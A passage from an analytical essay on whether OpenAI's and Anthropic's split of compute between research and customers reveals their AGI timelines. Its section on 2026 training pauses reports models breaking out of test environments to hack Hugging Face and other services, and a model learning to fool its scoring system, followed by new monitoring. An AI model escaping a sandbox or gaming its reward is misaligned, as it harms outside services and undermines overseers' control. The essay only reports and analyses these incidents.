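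If agents speed up research, the gains might still shrink with each round. Cunningham and colleagues ask what conditions would make the gains grow instead. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that keeps getting faster even though the company adds no people or chips.

In their model, progress is a loop with three links. More research effort produces better algorithms, which reduce the compute needed to train an AI model of a given quality. Better algorithms make AI models more capable. More capable AI models add to research effort, alongside human researchers and the compute for experiments. The acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three links' strengths is greater than 1.

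For the first link, they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. A 1% rise in effort therefore eventually raises efficiency by about 1%, which gives the link a strength of 1. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, and estimate the second link's strength at 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points (6.5 times the natural logarithm of 2). The third link is how much research effort rises with each additional point, and it has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

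Nobody has measured the third link well, so Cunningham and colleagues estimated it from a staff survey. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its first coding agent. Studies at that time had found no clear benefit from AI for engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% a point, compounded, which is well below the threshold.

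Suppose each point a model gains raises research effort by 9%, and researchers find a way to double efficiency. The next model gains 4.5 points, which raises research effort by about 48%. That extra effort eventually improves efficiency by another 48%, and the next round improves it by about 25%. The feedback adds a lot to the original discovery but then fades. If each point raised research effort by 15% instead, the first doubling would lead to a second, then a third.

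The result is sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They cite a survey by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. They also cite an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. The table multiplies the three links under each assumption, keeping the growth of research effort the same.

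| Productivity gain over 16 points | Gain per point | Strength of the loop if efficiency triples each year | Strength if it rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the most optimistic pair of assumptions takes the loop above 1. But the survey averages over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. It may not happen if better algorithms work only on ever larger training runs, or if agents run short of compute for experiments. The loop could also speed up progress on tasks that are easy to check, such as programming, while other abilities improve slowly, in which case a company's research could accelerate without reaching AGI.

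The model also connects the loop with the compute split. Suppose a company divides its R&D budget, including salaries, to get the most research for its money. If it spends a share s on running agents, 1% more agents raises its research effort by about s per cent. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that one more point of capability is worth roughly 15% to 30% more agents, which puts the third link between 0.15s and 0.3s. For that link to reach 15%, the company would have to spend at least half of its R&D budget on running agents. Even the 9% from the survey would imply a share of 29% to 58%.

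If the real share is a few percent, managers are acting as if agents contribute much less than Anthropic's staff claimed. Or managers may not have caught up yet, since a share that grows a hundredfold in six months hasn't settled, and it takes time to build the tools that let agents do useful work. The formula also assumes that the best share stays the same as agents get cheaper or better, which may be wrong. Still, it suggests that a company that thought its agents were about to set off a self-sustaining acceleration should be moving towards spending a large part of its R&D budget on them.

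### Research automation or cheap office work

A company with no view about AGI might use as many agents because they cost less than staff. By the estimates above, the compute behind Anthropic's internal use in April cost about 15% of its payroll, which is worth paying if Claude makes employees 15% more productive. Even if we measure the cost by the sales Anthropic gave up, at list prices, Claude would only have to double what employees get done, and some of the workers in METR's survey reported gains that large.

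Some of the use is not for research. Anthropic's sales and operations teams also use Claude, and OpenAI mentions growing use in marketing and finance. OpenAI's researchers have increased their use faster than its other teams. We would expect this if managers wanted to automate research, but it would probably also happen at any company that let staff decide how much to use agents, because agents are better at programming than at most office work.

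Research agents can also pay for themselves by making models cheaper to serve. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with completing several efficiency improvements autonomously. Based on its February forecast, OpenAI will spend about $14 billion on serving compute in 2026. Agents that cut this by 7% would save about $1 billion, which is what they may cost to run. Even a company that expected decades of gradual progress would want to make that investment.

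Rapid growth in internal use is therefore weak evidence of when managers expect AGI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of AI companies that expect AGI soon would have shown such growth in 2026, and 85% of the others would have too. An observer who thought there was a 30% chance that a company expected AGI soon should raise that to only 32% after seeing this growth.

The amount of use could be more informative than its growth. If Anthropic's internal use really doubled every month until September, the compute for it cost about three times as much as the payroll by then. Savings on labour alone would justify that cost only if Claude made staff more than four times as productive. To spend that much, managers would have to believe employees' own reports of how much Claude helps, or expect the research to be worth far more than the labour Claude saves.

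## What do companies cut when research and customers compete for compute?

Managers' priorities are clearer when they have to take compute away from someone than when they give their staff cheap AI agents.

### What managers reveal by cutting something

A company that gives 70% of its compute to R&D over a year assigns millions of chip-hours, most of them probably without much argument. Decisions about what to cut concern the last few chip-hours, which are worth about as much to researchers as to customers. Suppose a customer would pay $6 for an hour of a chip's output. If managers leave the chip with a researcher, they must think the research is worth at least $6, and if they give it to the customer, they must think the research is worth less. The company could make either choice and still average 70% for the year.

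When managers move a chip from a user to research, how much we learn about the value they place on the research depends on which user loses the chip. If it is a free user who brings in 10 cents an hour, we learn only that they value an hour of research on that chip at more than 10 cents.

A rise in demand can also change the best split, even if nobody changes their mind about AGI. In the logarithmic model used earlier, a company gives research 70 of its 100 units of compute if doubling research compute is worth $70 billion and doubling serving compute is worth $30 billion. If a popular new product raises the value of doubling serving compute to $45 billion, research should get only 61 units. We would therefore learn something new about the managers' expectations if the company moved no units to customers, or 30, but not if it moved nine.

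Outsiders also need to know where the freed chips went. Companies usually announce what they are cutting but are vague about who benefits.

### OpenAI takes chips from its researchers

OpenAI reassesses its compute budget every quarter, according to Fortune (2024). Greg Brockman told taekim, in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that every team has people whose productivity depends directly on how much compute they get, and that the company's most intense internal conversations are about dividing it. A change made between quarterly reviews is especially informative, because managers must have thought it too urgent to wait.

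OpenAI seems to have made such a change in March 2025, when it released an image generator that became hugely popular. The company didn't have enough compute to meet demand, so it took "a bunch of compute from research", as Brockman said in a video quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*. He called this "sacrificing the future for the present".

This is the clearest known case of a leading AI company choosing between research and customers, and it chose customers. A company that expected AGI within months would probably have let the image generator run slowly rather than take compute from research.

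But OpenAI may have lost little research. Brockman didn't say how many chips it moved or for how long. If it moved a fifth of its research compute for a month, it lost the equivalent of six days of research. A manager who expects AGI in six months would be losing about 3% of the remaining time, but one who expects it in three years would be losing only about 0.5%. The second manager could reasonably accept that loss to win millions of new users, especially if they would otherwise have gone to a rival.

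Brockman also had a reason to exaggerate the pain, since the video argued for more data centres. Gizmodo suspected he was partly excusing OpenAI for falling behind Google. The decision is therefore fairly good evidence that OpenAI's managers didn't expect AGI within a year, and weak evidence against slightly longer timelines.

### Altman's order of priority

OpenAI ran short of compute again when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users disliked the new model's colder manner, and their complaints forced OpenAI to bring back the older GPT-4o (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). Altman then published OpenAI's priorities for compute, which The Stack reproduced. Paying ChatGPT users came first and would get more total use than before GPT-5. OpenAI would then serve developers who build on its models, up to the capacity already set aside for them,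 which allowed about 30% growth. Next it would improve the free version of ChatGPT, and only after that take on further demand.

Altman's list doesn't include research. He may have set aside the researchers' chips beforehand, in which case customers bore the whole shortage, or he may have meant to give researchers whatever compute customers didn't use. OpenAI's R&D compute for 2025 seems to have exceeded its projection, which makes the first explanation more likely. But the list divides compute only among customers, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI would have taken from them for research.

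The position of free users is more revealing, because Altman put them ahead of new customers who would have paid. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at the time, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI adds new ChatGPT third-party tool connectors to Dropbox, MS Teams*. Most of the benefit of keeping free users happy comes over several years, as some of them start paying or see advertisements. A manager who expected AGI very soon would value that benefit less than money to buy chips. But Altman was also trying to repair a bad launch, and the 30% allowance meant he didn't expect to turn developers away immediately. So the list is only very weak evidence that he expected AGI to take longer.

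### The closure of Sora

On 24 March 2026 OpenAI said it would close Sora, the video app it had launched six months earlier, along with the Sora website and developer service. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), the company wanted to concentrate its staff and compute on fewer things. CNN's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch* reports that OpenAI said it had to make trade-offs on products with high compute costs. The Decoder's *Disney pulls out of OpenAI partnership* reports that in an internal memo OpenAI also ruled out adding Sora to ChatGPT, because it needed the compute more urgently for its core priorities.

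Sora cost about $1 million a day to run, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI cuts Sora with $1M-a-day costs to free up resources* (2026). At $2 per chip-hour, that money would rent about 21,000 chips, a little over 1% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Giving all of them to researchers would raise R&D's share of compute by only about one percentage point. Keeping Sora out of ChatGPT may have saved much more, since hundreds of millions of people might have used it there.

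OpenAI probably didn't give all the freed chips to researchers. It said focusing its compute would help it "innovate faster" and serve "enterprises and developers" more efficiently. Axios reports that OpenAI had just completed initial development of its next family of models, which would soon need chips to serve customers.

Brockman explained the decision by telling the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that OpenAI had two top priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems for its users, and wouldn't have enough compute even for those (interview transcribed in Versolexis' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). Both are products, so OpenAI was mainly choosing which customers to serve.

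OpenAI was also choosing between two lines of research. Brockman said Sora's models are built very differently from the GPT models, and OpenAI didn't have enough compute to pursue both for these products. He expected the GPT models to lead to AGI "within the next couple years". When Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something important by neglecting video, Brockman agreed that it might, but said a company has to bet on something. On his account, OpenAI closed Sora because it expected AGI soon and thought video wasn't the quickest way to get there.

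Sora's falling popularity is a simpler explanation for its closure. Downloads had dropped 45% by January. The Decoder says this was probably the deciding factor, since OpenAI would be unlikely to close an app that was growing fast. Chinese companies also sold better video models for less, and film studios objected to how Sora used their characters.

The loss of Disney's investment complicates both explanations. Disney had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI as part of a deal to license its characters for Sora, and withdrew when the app closed, before paying anything. That sum would have covered Sora's running costs for more than two and a half years, so OpenAI seems to have had a greater shortage of chips or managers' attention than of money. But Disney would have received shares in return, which OpenAI could presumably sell to another investor.

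Demand explains why OpenAI took chips from researchers for its image generator, whose use had surged, and why it closed Sora a year later, after its use had fallen. Brockman also pointed out that, unlike Sora, ChatGPT's image generator is based on the GPT design, so OpenAI can improve it without a separate line of research. Almost any company short of chips would close an unpopular video app, whether or not it was racing to AGI, so we learn very little from this case about when OpenAI expects AGI.

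### Limits and prices at Anthropic

Anthropic can ration Claude by limiting how much each subscriber uses. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly price, so a limit costs the company much less revenue than turning away a business that pays per token.

Suppose two subscribers each pay $100 a month, and one uses $20 of compute while the other uses $90. Limiting the second to $50 saves Anthropic $40 of compute, with no loss of revenue if the subscriber stays. If the subscriber leaves, Anthropic loses $100 of revenue but saves $90 of compute. A company that expects AGI to be far off would therefore impose the same limit and give the compute to customers who pay more for it.

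Unless some of the unmet demand that Anthropic reported to investors came from businesses ready to pay the full price, that demand is not strong evidence that the company values research highly.

In September 2026, Anthropic said that its new Opus 5.5 model costs customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5, and that Fable 5.1 costs them about 25% less than Fable 5 for typical work, according to Tom's Hardware. Both savings came partly from lower prices and partly from greater efficiency. If Anthropic preserved its margins, as it said it did, its own cost of serving a task with Opus 5.5 also fell by about 40%.

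Anthropic could have kept the old price per task and moved some of the chips freed by Opus 5.5 to research. With lower prices, customers will probably use Claude more, and if they ask for 67% more tasks, they will use all the compute saved and leave none for research. A manager who thought the next year of research would decide who builds AGI would be reluctant to let that happen. But Anthropic was also losing customers to cheaper competitors, and managers might have cut prices to stop that almost regardless of when they expected AGI. The price cuts are therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's managers think AGI is further away.

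### Withholding the strongest models

In Dean's AI 2027 forecast, the leading company delays the release of its best models while it uses them for its own research. The restrictions Anthropic and OpenAI placed on their strongest models in 2026 look similar.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two levels of access. Ordinary customers get models such as Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that block prohibited hacking, while selected partners get Claude Mythos 5 without those safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is more widely available, but the company's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that only a small group of testers would initially be able to use it for advanced cybersecurity work.

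Both companies say they did this for safety. A shortage of compute is also a plausible reason. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told CNBC while explaining the Sora decision that the company often holds back models because it lacks compute.

The form of a restriction can help show whether a company is short of chips or worried about misuse. A company short of chips would limit how much customers use a model or charge more for it, while one worried about misuse would limit what they do with it, however much they offered to pay. OpenAI restricted Astra in the second way, by training it to refuse harmful hacking requests. Astra refused 91.5% of them in a test where its predecessor refused 59%. This probably saves little compute, because customers can still use Astra for everything else. The motive for restricting Mythos 5 is harder to judge, because limiting a model to selected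 partners reduces both misuse and the number of chips it needs.

Outsiders can also check whether a company's own researchers use the model freely, as they do in Dean's forecast. In August 2026, OpenAI instead began monitoring all internal use of Astra with tools and kept many of its researchers' Astra projects on hold. Anthropic extended its monitoring to most internal use of agents. Both companies restricted their own researchers as well as their customers, so they were probably more concerned about safety than keeping an advantage.

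The same question applies to a newer OpenAI model. Expansión's *Queremos asegurarnos de que sea seguro* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed the model's release in late September over internal safety concerns. If OpenAI let its researchers use it heavily while customers waited, the delay would be some evidence that the company expects AGI soon. If OpenAI restricted its researchers too, the delay would be evidence only that it thought the model was unsafe.

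### The training pauses of 2026

Safety incidents also led both companies to stop some of their research. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, along with four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped its strongest models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then let projects resume one at a time as it judged them safe. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

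OpenAI forecast spending $32 billion on R&D compute in 2026, or about $1.2 billion every two weeks. If the paused training normally used a quarter of that (an invented share), pausing it for two weeks would have freed about $300 million of compute.

OpenAI hasn't said where those chips went. Some probably stayed in research, because smaller training runs and tests continued, and OpenAI moved safety projects to its newly secured clusters first. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes this as a shift of resources towards safety. Other chips may have stood idle, because projects were waiting for secure clusters rather than for chips. OpenAI could have used them to serve customers, but nothing it has published suggests that it did, and converting a research cluster for a two-week pause may not have been worth the effort.

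The new safeguards will take compute from research for longer than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. It treats this as an internal research expense and won't pass it on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Dean expected monitoring to take 4% of the leading company's compute by the end of 2027. OpenAI would reach that level if the inference it monitored used 20% of its compute, but it hasn't disclosed how much inference it monitors.

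Anthropic's pause was narrower. After its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, it stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (sets of practice tasks with a way of scoring them) for several weeks. Anthropic hasn't said what happened to the compute either, but a training run can usually draw on many environments, so it could have used the same chips to train on the remaining ones. *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems* argues that this pause was plausibly much more expensive than Anthropic's pause in hacking tests, but that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI came close to stopping completely.

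Anthropic had made similar decisions before these incidents became public. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to fool its scoring system. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, reassigned some researchers, and paused work on most new product features. Both research and products lost staff, so we can infer little from this about which of the two Anthropic values more.

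In the summer pauses, the companies stopped research but kept serving customers. The danger came mainly from models that the companies were testing or training with fewer safeguards than customers' models have. OpenAI says its later tests suggest that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Taking compute from customers would therefore have done little to reduce the danger, so the pauses are weak evidence that the companies put customers first or that their managers think AGI is far away.

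Managers could also have paused training regardless of when they expected AGI. Those who think it is near may fear losing control of it more than losing two weeks of training, while those who think it is decades away may fear lawsuits and new regulation.

OpenAI's treatment of safety research has changed more noticeably. In 2023 it promised a new safety team 20% of the compute it had secured, to be used over four years. Six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that the team received far less. In August 2026 safety projects had first priority for secure clusters. OpenAI may have come to think dangerous AI is closer, but it had also just suffered an embarrassing public failure.

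Brockman said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that safety and security were becoming "almost the bottleneck" to development. If that is true, more chips wouldn't always speed up research, and a company could give customers more compute without slowing its progress towards AGI. The compute split would then be a worse guide to when managers expect AGI.

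In none of these cases did a company openly move chips from full-price customers to researchers, which would be the clearest sign that it expects AGI soon. In the table, "short" means that expecting AGI within about two years would make managers more likely to make the decision, and "long" means that it would make them less likely to.

| Decision | Who or what lost out | Who or what benefited | Main alternative explanation | Expectations it points to |
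|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moves research chips to its image generator, March 2025 | Research | ChatGPT users | The surge was brief and research lost little | Long, weakly |
| Altman's order of priority, August 2025 | New customers beyond planned growth | Paying users, existing developers, then free users | OpenAI was repairing a bad launch | Long, very weakly |
| OpenAI closes Sora, March 2026 | Video users | Core models and business products | Sora was losing users | Neither |
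| Anthropic limits subscribers' use of Claude | Heavy users on fixed prices | Other customers or research | Extra use brings in little revenue | Neither |
| Anthropic cuts prices, September 2026 | Possibly research | Customers | Competition | Long, weakly |
| Anthropic and OpenAI restrict their strongest models, 2026 | Customers who want the restricted abilities | Unclear | Safety, or a shortage of chips for Mythos 5 | Neither |
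| OpenAI pauses training, August 2026 | Large training runs | Safety research; the rest is unknown | Fear of further incidents | Neither |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training environments, summer 2026 | Part of its reinforcement learning | Probably other training | Fear of further incidents | Neither |
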